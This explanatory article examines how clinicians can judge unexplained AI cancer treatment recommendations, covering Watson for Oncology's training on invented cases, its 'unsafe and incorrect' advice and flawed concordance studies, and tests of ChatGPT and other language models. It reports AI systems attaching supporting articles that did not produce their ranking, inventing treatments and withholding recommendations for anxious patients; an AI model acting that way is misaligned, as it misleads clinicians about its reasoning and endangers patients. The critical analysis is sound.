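# How clinicians can assess unexplained treatment recommendations from AI decision-support systems

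## How software recommends a treatment and why its reasons may be missing

A decision-support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Some systems only warn that two drugs interact, while others recommend a treatment. A recommendation is unexplained if it comes without reasons, or with reasons that nobody can show produced it. For example, an oncologist might enter the case of a patient who has just had surgery for stage III colon cancer, in which the tumour has spread to nearby lymph nodes but not to other organs, and the software might return only "capecitabine plus oxaliplatin".

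The advice appears sound. Capecitabine is a fluoropyrimidine, and the *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025* describes the benefit of a fluoropyrimidine with oxaliplatin at this stage as well established. But two test results could change that assessment, and the line doesn't show whether the software had either.

One concerns the patient's genes. The body converts capecitabine into fluorouracil, and an enzyme called DPD breaks down more than 80% of the fluorouracil. Some people have almost no working DPD because of variants in the DPYD gene, and the drug can kill them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now wants clinicians to test for these variants before treatment unless the patient cannot wait. The FDA's *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)* advises against the drug for patients with complete DPD deficiency and recommends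 an individualized dose for those with partial deficiency.

The other result concerns the tumour. In roughly 12% of stage III cases, the cancer cells have lost the machinery that corrects copying errors in DNA, which is called mismatch repair deficiency. The ATOMIC trial gave 712 such patients chemotherapy, either alone or with the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab. *Adjuvant Atezolizumab for Stage III Deficient Mismatch Repair Colon Cancer* (Wu, Weng and Yuan, 2026) reports that after three years 86.3% of patients on the combination were alive without recurrence, against 76.2% on chemotherapy alone. The FDA approved the combination in October 2026. In the announcement by Genentech, the drug's maker, a lead investigator said that the standard treatment after surgery had not previously differed by mismatch repair status. Software with older medical knowledge would therefore make the same recommendation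 for every stage III patient, which would have been right until recently. The trial does not settle every case. Wu and colleagues note that overall survival did not differ at the first analysis and that severe side effects were more common with atezolizumab (84.1% against 71.9%).

Before acting, the oncologist would want to know which facts the software had, how old its medical information is, which treatments it ranked lower, and whether a different test result would have changed the recommendation.

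### Guideline pathways and tumour boards

Without software, the oncologist would consult a guideline and colleagues. A guideline pathway is a branching chart. The reader starts with a diagnosis and stage, follows the branches for test results and other findings, and reaches a list of options. The best-known pathways in cancer care come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of 33 US cancer centres. NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that developing the guidelines involves 63 panels and more than 1,900 clinicians and researchers.

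Each panel reviews its guideline at least once a year and issues interim versions when a new trial or approval calls for one. Most recommendations are graded 2A, meaning that the panel agrees on them despite lower-level evidence. According to NCCN, the pathways offer a range of appropriate options, with some marked "preferred", and a panel may leave out situations that it expects in fewer than 5% of cases. Two oncologists can therefore follow the same pathway correctly and choose different drugs. The scientific rationale is in a separate discussion text. If that text isn't ready when a chart is updated, NCCN publishes the new chart anyway and watermarks the old discussion, so a recommendation can appear some time before its published rationale.

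The charts also change quickly. In 2025, the colon cancer panel added atezolizumab with chemotherapy as a preferred option for mismatch repair deficiency, the gastric cancer panel recommended testing every new patient for PD-L1, a marker for immunotherapy, and the liver cancer panel removed several drugs, including lenvatinib and sorafenib, from its options for later treatment (Doherty, *Experts Unpack the Most Notable NCCN Guideline Changes Heading Into 2026*, 2025).

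A tumour board is a meeting of specialists (surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists) that agrees a treatment plan for a patient with cancer. Boards now face more cases and more molecular data, which *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* gives as a main reason for bringing in software. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTumorBoard*, transcribed discussions of 611 cases from YouTube recordings and found a median of 17 minutes and 28 speaking turns per case. In one case, a participant proposed a second course of radiation to the area where the patient's prostate had been. The radiation oncologist then brought up the earlier dose, 71.8 gray, and the board dropped the proposal. After 32 turns the board settled on surveillance, guided by how fast a blood marker doubled. A one-line record that gave only "surveillance" would omit the earlier dose, which had ruled out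 more radiation.

*Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* reports that boards at one hospital with limited resources added to the surgeon's proposal for 38.4% of 216 patients and replaced it for another 25.0%. But a board's conclusion isn't necessarily right. In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, different boards received identical files on patients with locally advanced lung cancer and disagreed on both stage and treatment. The study may overstate the disagreement, since the boards asked for further tests in most cases and their plans were probably provisional. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* notes that disagreement is greatest in intermediate cases, where the evidence supports more than one strategy.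 Boards often acknowledge this uncertainty by recommending several options instead of one. In the 185 discussions analysed in *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings*, each one-point rise in rated uncertainty roughly doubled the odds that they would do so.

### Four ways to reach a recommendation

**Written rules.** Specialists and programmers can turn medical knowledge into if-then statements or a decision tree, which the software applies to the facts of the case. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on antibiotics for severe infections, worked this way. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how its users could inspect the reasoning. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the user could type WHY to see the rule it was applying. The program had already established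 that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a particular family of bacteria. If the user typed HOW and the number of a premise, the program showed the rule that had established it or noted that the user had supplied the fact.

This was possible because MYCIN kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including the clause at which a rule failed. Its advice and explanations came from the same record, so the explanations were faithful, meaning they gave the actual basis for the output. However, they did not go beyond the rules, so a user could see the 0.8 but not the evidence for it.

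Rule-based programs are still used in cancer care. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 studies that compared software with clinicians' decisions. One of the programs it covers is Oncoguide, a Dutch program that shows the guideline's evidence beside each recommendation. The reasons behind written rules are missing mainly when a company keeps the rules secret, but sometimes there is no rule to show. In a colorectal cancer study, Dutch decision trees agreed with the tumour board in 81% of cases, and in 92% of the disagreements the guideline had no recommendation for the patient.

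**Imitation of experts.** Developers collect cases together with the treatment that specialists chose, and a program learns to reproduce the choice. IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose training used hypothetical patients, is the best-known product of this type. A smaller example in the review by Oehring and colleagues used 1,065 breast cancer cases from a tumour board. On the broader of two readings of the board's decisions, the best model correctly identified 93% of the patients for whom the board had recommended chemotherapy and 89% of those for whom it had not. The NCCN guidelines, applied to the same patients, correctly identified 97% and 12% respectively. The model had evidently learned something about this board's restraint that the guidelines do not contain. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether that restraint was good judgement or local habit.

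The reason for such a recommendation would have to come from the experts, but the training data usually record only their conclusions. A clinician can read a single small decision tree and see that age and tumour location led it to recommend a given operation. This explains how the model predicted the board's choice, but not why the board made it. The breast cancer model combined the votes of many trees, so there was no single path to read.

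**Prediction from past patients.** A third kind of program uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate what will happen to a patient, such as recurrence or a toxic reaction. Recommending a treatment takes two further steps. The first is to estimate the benefit of adding a drug, which is the risk with standard treatment minus the risk when the patient also receives the drug. Someone must then decide how large a benefit justifies the side effects. In the ATOMIC trial, the average three-year risk of recurrence or death was 23.8% on chemotherapy alone and 13.7% with atezolizumab added, a benefit of about ten percentage points. A model built only on patients who had chemotherapy could estimate the 23.8% accurately but would contain no information about the benefit. *Machine learning for chemotherapy decision-making in breast cancer using large language model* observes that prediction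 models often sort patients into risk groups without adequately assessing what chemotherapy would do for the individual.

Some programs directly learn a treatment policy, which maps a patient's condition at each point to the next action. The method, reinforcement learning, scores each action by the results that follow, using a reward the developers define, such as survival minus a penalty for side effects. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* names radiotherapy as a main use, where the program adjusts doses or schedules as the patient responds. When the policy is learned from old records, a serious problem is that doctors did not assign treatments at random. If they gave the stronger drug mostly to sicker patients, the drug will look worse than it is, and the program can correct for this only as far as the records show how sick the patients were.

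For a simple risk score, the reason is a short list of factors and their weights, which a company may or may not publish. For a large model, the reason lies in thousands or millions of interacting numbers, and any summary short enough to read leaves most of them out. The choice of method can also affect which treatment the software recommends. The Lung Cancer Assistant, a British prototype, used both a rule-based and a probabilistic method. The rule-based recommendations exactly matched the recorded treatments of English patients in 57% of cases, compared with 27% for the probabilistic ones. When partial matches were included, the rates were 79% and 76%.

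**Text generation.** A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system trained to produce text. It builds an answer one word or word fragment at a time, each time calculating how likely the possible continuations are and selecting one. Language models can usually give reasons for their advice. For the colon cancer patient, a model would readily supply a regimen and a paragraph of reasons, perhaps with the names of trials. Those reasons may reflect what led to the regimen, or they may just be the kind that usually accompany such a regimen in medical writing. A reader cannot tell which from the text alone. Finding out requires experiments that test whether changing a stated reason changes the advice.

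In tests by Li and colleagues, the best model that simulated a whole tumour board scored 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the real board's conclusion. Another language model did the scoring, and a second human board might not have scored 5 either, so the result is better read as a measure of agreement with these particular boards than as an error rate.

Developers also combine methods. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* (Delourme, Redjdal and colleagues, 2025) describes work on joining language models to OncoDoc2, a rule-based program for breast cancer. In such a product, the treatment recommendation could come from a decision tree and the explanation from the language model, and a clinician would need to know which part produced each.

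### Concordance and four separate questions

Most studies of these tools report concordance, the share of cases in which the advice matches a reference such as a guideline or a tumour board's decision. Concordance depends heavily on what counts as a match. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers commonly counted either of the first two categories as agreement. In one lung cancer study reviewed by Oehring and colleagues, concordance was 85%, but in 51% of all cases the patient's treatment was only "for consideration". Studies also used different references, such as a board's decision, a single physician's decision or the treatment the patient actually received.

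Concordance with experts can also rise because the tool has influenced them. Agreement between a French tumour board and OncoDoc2 was 72.9% without the program and 93.4% with it. The board may have corrected its own lapses, or it may have deferred to the program. Agreement with experts therefore leaves much unresolved, and it helps to consider four questions separately.

| Question | For the patient with colon cancer | Evidence that bears on it |
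|---|---|---|
| Is the advice correct for this patient? | Do the DPYD result, the mismatch repair status and other illnesses permit it? | The patient's record, the current guideline, specialists' judgement |
| Is it stable? | Does the same regimen come back on a second run, or after someone rewords the notes? | Repeated runs with identical and trivially altered input |
| Are its stated reasons faithful? | If the software cites the stage, would another stage have changed the regimen? | The rules themselves, or experiments that alter the cited fact |
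| Do patients do better when clinicians use it? | Do such patients live longer, or suffer less harm from treatment? | A comparison of patients treated with and without the software |

A system that does well on one question may do badly on another. A rule-based program not updated since 2024 would give our patient the same regimen every time and display the exact rule it used, but that rule would be out of date if the tumour is mismatch repair deficient. A language model could name the right regimen but support it with a trial that does not exist. It could also name a different regimen tomorrow. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* treats standardised prompts as essential for getting comparable advice from repeated runs.

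Correct advice may not help a patient if the oncologist would have chosen the same treatment anyway or if the patient never receives that treatment. At the University Hospital Bonn, clinicians fully carried out 80.1% of 3,815 tumour board recommendations, according to *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions*. The most common reason for departing from a recommendation was that the patient wanted something else.

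## IBM's Watson for Oncology and its training on hypothetical patients

IBM built Watson to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. After Watson won in 2011, the company looked for a business use and chose health care, beginning with cancer. In 2012, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed to train the software to recommend treatments. IBM began selling the product, Watson for Oncology, a few years later and did more business in Asia than in the United States. The software presented plenty of supporting material with its recommendations but did not use that material to produce them. Outsiders know this mainly because journalists interviewed the doctors who trained the software and later obtained IBM's internal slides.

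### What the clinician saw

Someone at the hospital first entered the patient's details, often by hand. The details listed for colorectal cancer in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) include age, medical history, stage, earlier chemotherapy, tumour mutations and the number of lymph nodes examined.

Watson showed "recommended" treatments in green, those "for consideration" in orange and those "not recommended" in red. According to *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), green meant strong evidence for the treatment and orange meant a suitable alternative that depended on clinical judgement. Red meant strong evidence against the treatment or a contraindication, a condition in the patient that makes a treatment unsafe. The clinician could also open published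 studies supporting a recommended treatment, along with its side effects, prescribing information and any clinical trials that suited the patient.

IBM's own staff defined green, the colour for "recommended" treatments, differently. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), which several of them co-wrote with a New Jersey cancer centre, uses "recommended" to mean the approach that Sloan Kettering preferred. The two definitions agree when the hospital's preference is based on strong evidence. When the evidence is limited, a doctor in Seoul or Bangkok could not tell from the colour whether it reflected a large trial or the custom of one hospital in New York.

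### Who decided the colours

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints a September 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT. STAT sat in on a session at which three Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers prepared the software for bladder cancer. When they discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the surgeon noted that removing the bladder seldom cures them. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist pointed out that they didn't have a randomised trial for every decision and that it was hard to know what should be green (recommended) without one, but the group still had to assign the colours.

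The software learned these doctors' preferences. It did not learn whether the hospital's patients had lived longer on one treatment than on another.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) describes two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. One or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, which were patients invented by the hospital's doctors. By July 2017 there were 635 such cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, the most and fewest among eight cancers. Norden noted that the numbers had been set without statistical advice.

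Seven yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the tumour has spread or whether the kidneys work normally, can combine in 128 ways. The 106 ovarian cases could not have included every combination even once, and a real patient's file contains far more than seven relevant facts. These gaps matter less when many combinations call for the same treatment, because software can recommend the same treatment for similar patients. They matter a great deal when one unusual fact should overturn the usual choice, since a doctor who invents cases may not think to include that fact.

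Sloan Kettering had a fair argument for using invented patients. It told STAT that training had begun with historical cases in 2014, but that IBM found synthetic cases, designed to represent groups of the hospital's real patients, better suited to the task. Historical records reflect the care given at the time, and standards had been changing quickly. Synthetic cases could also include more treatment options than the hospital's patients had received.

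But invented cases also go out of date. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said in the 2017 investigation that keeping them current had been a struggle. One conference presentation had just changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, and retraining Watson took much longer. The hospital would also have needed to show that the invented patients resembled real ones. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want to see such a validation.

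IBM described the training differently in public. Two months before the 2018 article, one of its senior vice presidents said Watson had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results. Customers believed something similar. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said he told patients they were getting a "worldwide consultation". In their colorectal study, published after the slides became public, Kim and colleagues still attributed Watson's ranking to training on thousands of cases from clinical practice. An oncologist who looked up the basis of Watson's advice in 2019 could therefore have found an incorrect explanation in a scientific journal.

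### Whether the articles produced the ranking

According to the investigation in Scientific American, Watson's recommendations came from its training by Sloan Kettering's doctors. When a user asked for advice, the software also searched the literature, some of which the hospital had selected, for studies to support the recommendation. These studies appeared on the screen, where they could be mistaken for Watson's reasons.

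Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only after such spread. The supporting study had a relevant-looking title, but it showed that taxanes worked in patients whose cancer *had* spread to the lymph nodes. Kang could not find out why Watson recommended the drug. The doctors who trained the software may have had a good reason, based on other evidence or experience, but the software had no record of it.

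Other descriptions of Watson give the literature a larger role. McNamara and colleagues write that it processed journals, textbooks and guidelines under the guidance of Sloan Kettering's training. Kim and colleagues report that the candidate treatments came from the NCCN guidelines and the hospital's database, and that the scoring method was confidential. Outsiders therefore could not test the literature's role directly by removing a study and checking whether the ranking changed. Still, the first-hand reporting and Kang's example indicate that the software attached the articles to a ranking it already had. Published research influenced the ranking indirectly, through what the trainers had read, but the displayed articles did not faithfully explain it.

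The articles nevertheless affected how clinicians felt about the advice. At Jupiter, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already identified for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of them said that the articles made him more confident in the choice. The articles may well have been good evidence for the regimen, but they did not independently confirm Watson's green label, because the software had looked for articles that supported the label.

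### The bevacizumab recommendation and the replies

Norden's slides included the example of a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended combination chemotherapy with bevacizumab. Bevacizumab carries a boxed warning about severe or fatal haemorrhage, and doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. The treatment belonged in the red group under Watson's definitions.

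A clinician could have rejected this advice using the drug's label alone, without knowing how Watson worked. But the clinician could not have learned from the label why the error happened. The software may have had no way to register the bleeding, or it may have registered the bleeding and still ranked the drug highly. The second fault would be more worrying, because it could affect other contraindications that the hospital had entered correctly.

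Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the case was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received the advice. The hospital added that Watson offered safe options and that the treating physician had to make the decision. IBM said it had released 11 software updates in the previous year and had added national guidelines for several cancers.

These replies do not explain everything in the slides. Norden reported that both IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". He also wrote that Sloan Kettering's advice departed from the NCCN guidelines and sometimes relied on an unconventional reading of the evidence. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents, but this is weak reassurance because the slides were about training and customer complaints, and nothing in STAT's account suggests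 that IBM had tracked how patients fared.

Relying on the treating physician also assumes that the physician knows enough to object. The 2017 investigation describes a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no oncology specialists and followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time. Its patients may have gained the most from the software, since generalists with little cancer training would otherwise have chosen their treatment, but they were also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a mistake.

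### How the studies counted agreement

IBM's main public evidence for Watson was its concordance with oncologists' decisions, often those of a tumour board. In the best-known result, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. According to the investigation in Scientific American, all but one of the studies published by September 2017 had come from a paying customer or had IBM staff among their authors. Norden co-authored the Bengaluru paper, yet his internal slides described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

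Part of the explanation is that most studies counted orange treatments as agreement. Later studies did the same but also gave the breakdown, such as *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020), from Wenzhou, China. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, took the breakdown for Bengaluru from the full paper. That breakdown covers the first comparison, before the board looked at any case again.

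| Study | Patients | Board's choice was green | Board's choice was green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, breast cancer, India | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues, colorectal cancer, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, gastric cancer, South Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Mao and colleagues, colorectal cancer, China | 175 | 44.0% | 66.9% |

Coiera objects that the broader count compares the board's single choice with a list of unknown length. If the list has ten treatments, the board's choice will probably be among them. Reporting how far down the list the choice appeared would have been more informative. On the other hand, a mismatch with Watson's green category is not necessarily an error. In the Korean colorectal study, the board's decisions fell within the NCCN guidelines in 97.1% of cases and Watson's in roughly 90%, so many of the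 disagreements were probably between acceptable regimens.

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies and reported overall agreement of 81.5% with orange included and 52.7% for green alone, but these figures need correcting before they are compared. The 81.5% represents 1,473 matches among 1,807 patients, whereas the paper's breakdown by stage has 1,026 matches in stages I to III and 496 in stage IV, a total of 1,522, or 84.2%. The higher total appears to be right, because seven of the studies contain 1,462 matches and the Korean colorectal study supplies the remaining 60.

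The 52.7% figure covers a larger group of 2,463 patients, which includes a colon cancer study that did not report the orange group separately. For the 1,738 patients with a complete breakdown, agreement was 84.1% when orange options were counted and 55.2% when they were not. In almost 10% of these cases, the board had chosen a treatment that Watson marked red.

Agreement also depends on which patients a study leaves out. The Bengaluru researchers excluded four rarer kinds of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them. Zhou and colleagues mention a Chinese lung cancer study that started with 182 patients and dropped 33 whom Watson could not handle. Agreement among the remaining 149 was 65.8% (98 patients). Counting the 33 as failures to agree would lower the figure to 54%, which is the number a hospital needs if it wants to know how often the software will be useful.

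### Why a second look raised agreement in Bengaluru

The rise in agreement from 73% to 93% in Bengaluru came from a second review. Watson gave its advice in 2016, but some of the board's decisions dated from 2014 and 2015, before certain drugs and guidelines were available. Letting the board reconsider was reasonable, but according to the paper's abstract, it reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson.

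If a tool chose between two acceptable treatments by tossing a coin, it would agree with the board on about 50 of 100 patients. If the board then reviewed all 100 files again and changed its mind on one in five, for reasons unrelated to the tool, it would abandon 10 of the 50 agreements and turn 10 of the 50 disagreements into agreements. The total would stay at 50, as expected from a coin toss.

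If the board looks again only at the 50 disagreements, it still turns 10 of them into agreements, but it has no chance to reverse any of the existing agreements. Agreement rises to 60, and another round on the remaining 40 disagreements would bring it to 68, even though the tool has not improved. Even the original 50 matches were due to chance, which a raw percentage does not account for.

In Bengaluru, the board re-reviewed only the roughly 172 cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, and about 128 of them became agreements. If the board had also re-reviewed the roughly 466 agreements and moved away from Watson's options in one in ten of them, the final agreement rate would have been about 86%. Blinding the second review should have kept the board from deliberately siding with Watson, but it could not correct for re-reviewing only the disagreements.

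Coiera therefore regards 73% as the only usable figure. It may slightly understate Watson's performance, since the board's older decisions could not have included newer drugs. Only a second review of all 638 cases would have settled the matter. Later research has nevertheless used the 93% figure. The breast cancer total in the meta-analysis is too high to have come from the 73% figure, even if Watson's recommendations had matched for every patient in the other two breast cancer studies. Using 73% would lower the overall agreement from 84.2% to about 77%.

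### Local causes of disagreement

The gastric cancer study by Choi and colleagues gives a reason for each of the 38 patients, out of 65, for whom the board did not choose a green treatment. For 19 of them, the board wanted to give S-1 after surgery, while Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation or a different drug combination. S-1 is a combination drug that is routine in South Korea but not in the United States. For another 11, all with metastatic cancer, the board and Watson chose different chemotherapy regimens, partly because Korean national insurance did not cover Watson's choices. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three declined an expensive drug that insurance would not pay for. The researchers attributed only two cases to Watson overlooking the patient's medical history. In one of these, the board wanted to reuse a regimen to which the patient had responded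 well.

These disagreements show that a Korean patient could receive advice shaped by American surgery, drug approvals and insurance, with nothing on the screen to indicate it. Few of them show that either side was medically wrong. Reported agreement on gastric cancer ranged from 12% in a Chinese study cited by Mao and colleagues to 78% in a Thai one cited by Choi and colleagues. The Korean figure of 87.7% may be too high, because the paper describes the board as deciding before Watson in one passage but as making the final decision with reference to Watson's advice in another.

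Missing information can also lower agreement. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, studied a common type of breast cancer in which a test of gene activity in the tumour helps identify women who do not need chemotherapy. Without the test result, Watson agreed with actual practice in 23.2% of cases and could not identify these women. Its advice improved greatly once the researchers added the result.

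### Whether following Watson helped patients

Even complete agreement could not show that patients did better, and two studies that seemed to go further have serious weaknesses. McNamara and colleagues asked oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer to choose treatments before and after seeing Watson's options. The share of choices that Watson rated green or orange rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. McNamara and colleagues describe this as better decision-making, but they measured the quality of a decision by its agreement with Watson.

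One of the test patients was an 85-year-old woman with stage III cancer. Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three breast cancer specialists chose chemotherapy. If a non-specialist had first chosen chemotherapy and then switched to hormone treatment, the switch would have counted as an improvement. The study does show that the software could change doctors' decisions, since the non-specialists altered about 39% of theirs, compared with 6.4% for the specialists.

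Mao and colleagues found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's green or orange options lived longer. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was about 2.8 times as high in the other patients. However, the researchers explain that some patients received a different treatment because they had other illnesses, little social support or too little money, and these patients might have died sooner whatever the software recommended. The study also had only 175 patients and no more than three years of follow-up.

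A trial that assigned patients or clinics at random could have separated the effect of the advice from these differences. In June 2017 Norden advised against a rigorous study at that point. Watson was already on sale around the world, and he warned that the results could be embarrassing or seriously damage the business.

### What became of Watson, and what hospitals could have asked

Lohr (2021) reported in the New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology by July 2021. Six months later, IBM agreed to sell health data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The firm's announcement (Francisco Partners, 2022) names several of the products, but not Watson for Oncology.

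After the 2018 revelations, Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* suggested that buyers ask whether a product has a record with similar patients and whether the vendor can demonstrate it on the hospital's own data. A hospital in Copenhagen had already compared Watson's advice with its own doctors' judgment, and it dropped the project after they agreed in only about 33% of cases. The low agreement showed that Watson's advice did not fit the hospital's practice, but not whether Watson or the doctors were right.

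More specific questions would have revealed how the recommendations came about:

- For this type of cancer, how many doctors decided which treatments are green, and where do they work?
- How many training cases were there, and were they real patients?
- Would the ranking change if the supporting articles were removed?
- Which treatments in use at our hospital can never appear on the list?
- In the concordance studies, how often was the board's first choice green, before anyone reviewed a case again?

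These questions are useful only if the answers are honest and well informed, and IBM's executives publicly gave a misleading account of the training data. A hospital could have tested some points itself. For example, it could have entered an invented lung cancer patient for whom Watson recommended bevacizumab, then added severe bleeding and checked whether the drug moved to red. If the software had no field for bleeding, the hospital would have learned that its doctors had to check for it themselves.

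## ChatGPT's cancer treatment advice and later comparisons with tumour boards

Unlike Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments from a prepared set, ChatGPT can name any treatment for any disease. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) asked it about breast, prostate and lung cancer in early 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They expected patients to ask the same questions. OpenAI replaced that model long ago, so its error rates are out of date, but later studies have had the same problems measuring the quality of the advice.

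### The 2023 test of ChatGPT

The researchers wrote 26 short descriptions of diagnoses, most of which gave the type of cancer and how far it had spread. They put each description into four differently worded questions, for a total of 104. Three oncologists scored every answer against the NCCN guidelines of 2021, the year GPT-3.5's training text ended. An answer did not have to list every suitable regimen, but everything it recommended had to be among the guidelines' options. None of the questions described an individual patient with other illnesses and test results, so the task was simpler than a tumour board's.

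ChatGPT recommended at least one treatment in 102 of the 104 answers. All 102 included a treatment that the guidelines supported, but 35 of them (34%) also included at least one that the guidelines did not support. In 13 of the 104 answers, the oncologists found an invented recommendation, meaning one that was not part of any recommended treatment. Most of these were real kinds of treatment suggested for the wrong situation, such as local treatment for cancer that had spread. None had entered the guidelines by the time of the study.

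Chen and colleagues note that even experts have difficulty detecting a wrong option mixed in with right ones. For example, an answer about small-cell lung cancer that has spread might list chemotherapy, immunotherapy, radiation to relieve symptoms, and surgery to remove the lung tumour. Surgery is wrong for this stage, but it looks familiar because surgeons do operate on small-cell cancer that is found very early. A reader can find the mistake only by checking each item against the stage. An oncologist checking only whether the answer contains the right treatment will find it and may stop there. The correct items also make the whole list look competent. An answer that was wrong throughout would be less dangerous, because any oncologist would reject it.

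All three oncologists gave the same score in only 322 of 520 judgements (62%). They disagreed most often when an answer was unclear, for example when it listed several treatments without specifying which ones to combine. A clinician reading such an answer alone would settle on one interpretation and might not know that a colleague would interpret it differently.

### How the wording of a question changes the advice

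Answers to the four wordings received the same scores on all five of the study's criteria for only 9 of the 26 diagnoses. The question that asked for a recommended treatment "according to NCCN" did best, with 19 of 26 answers entirely within the guidelines and one with an invented treatment. "What is the treatment for" followed by the diagnosis produced 17 answers within the guidelines and six with invented treatments. The other two wordings each produced 15 answers within the guidelines and three with invented treatments. Mentioning the guideline may have helped, but with 26 answers per wording, differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers also asked each question only once, so some of the variation may have been random.

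Newer models' recommendations still change with the wording of the prompt. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four versions of the cases of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may bleed. All three models gave a definite recommendation in every case written in the third person, but Claude gave none in 13 of the 67 cases when they were written in the voice of a patient anxious about treatment. All three also recommended surgical clipping less often when the case was written in the patient's voice. An oncologist who pastes in a patient's worried message instead of a clinical summary could see a similar shift, although the study did not test cancer cases.

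Results for the same model have also varied widely with study design. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists several early tests of GPT-3.5 in breast cancer. Agreement with experts was 16% in a study of 10 patients, 50% in one of 20 and 83% in another of 20. In studies this small, the choice of patients and the definition of agreement can affect the result more than the model does.

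### Five comparisons from 2026

Researchers soon began testing models on real patients' files instead of short diagnoses. Of the 31 studies in the review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, 29 compared a model's advice with a tumour board's decisions.

Five studies published between May and November 2026 tested more recent models. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used cases of pancreatic and bile duct cancer, including bile duct tumours inside the liver, from a South Korean hospital. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) came from Ankara, and *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) came from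 Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina. The German study *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared both the model's and the board's recommendations with the national guideline. *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* (Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues, 2026), from Bucharest, had no board records and used the treatment each patient had received as the comparison.

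| Study | Patients | Models | Main result | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 107, bile duct and pancreas | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First answers matched the board in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases | None |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | 300, colorectal | Gemini 2.5 with a guideline, MedGemma 27B without | Matched the board's type of treatment in 85% (Gemini) and 70% to 73% (MedGemma) | Harmful: 2.3% (Gemini), 12.3% to 14.7% (MedGemma) |
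| Babic and colleagues | 151, melanoma | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% to 94% of oncologists' ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree" | None |
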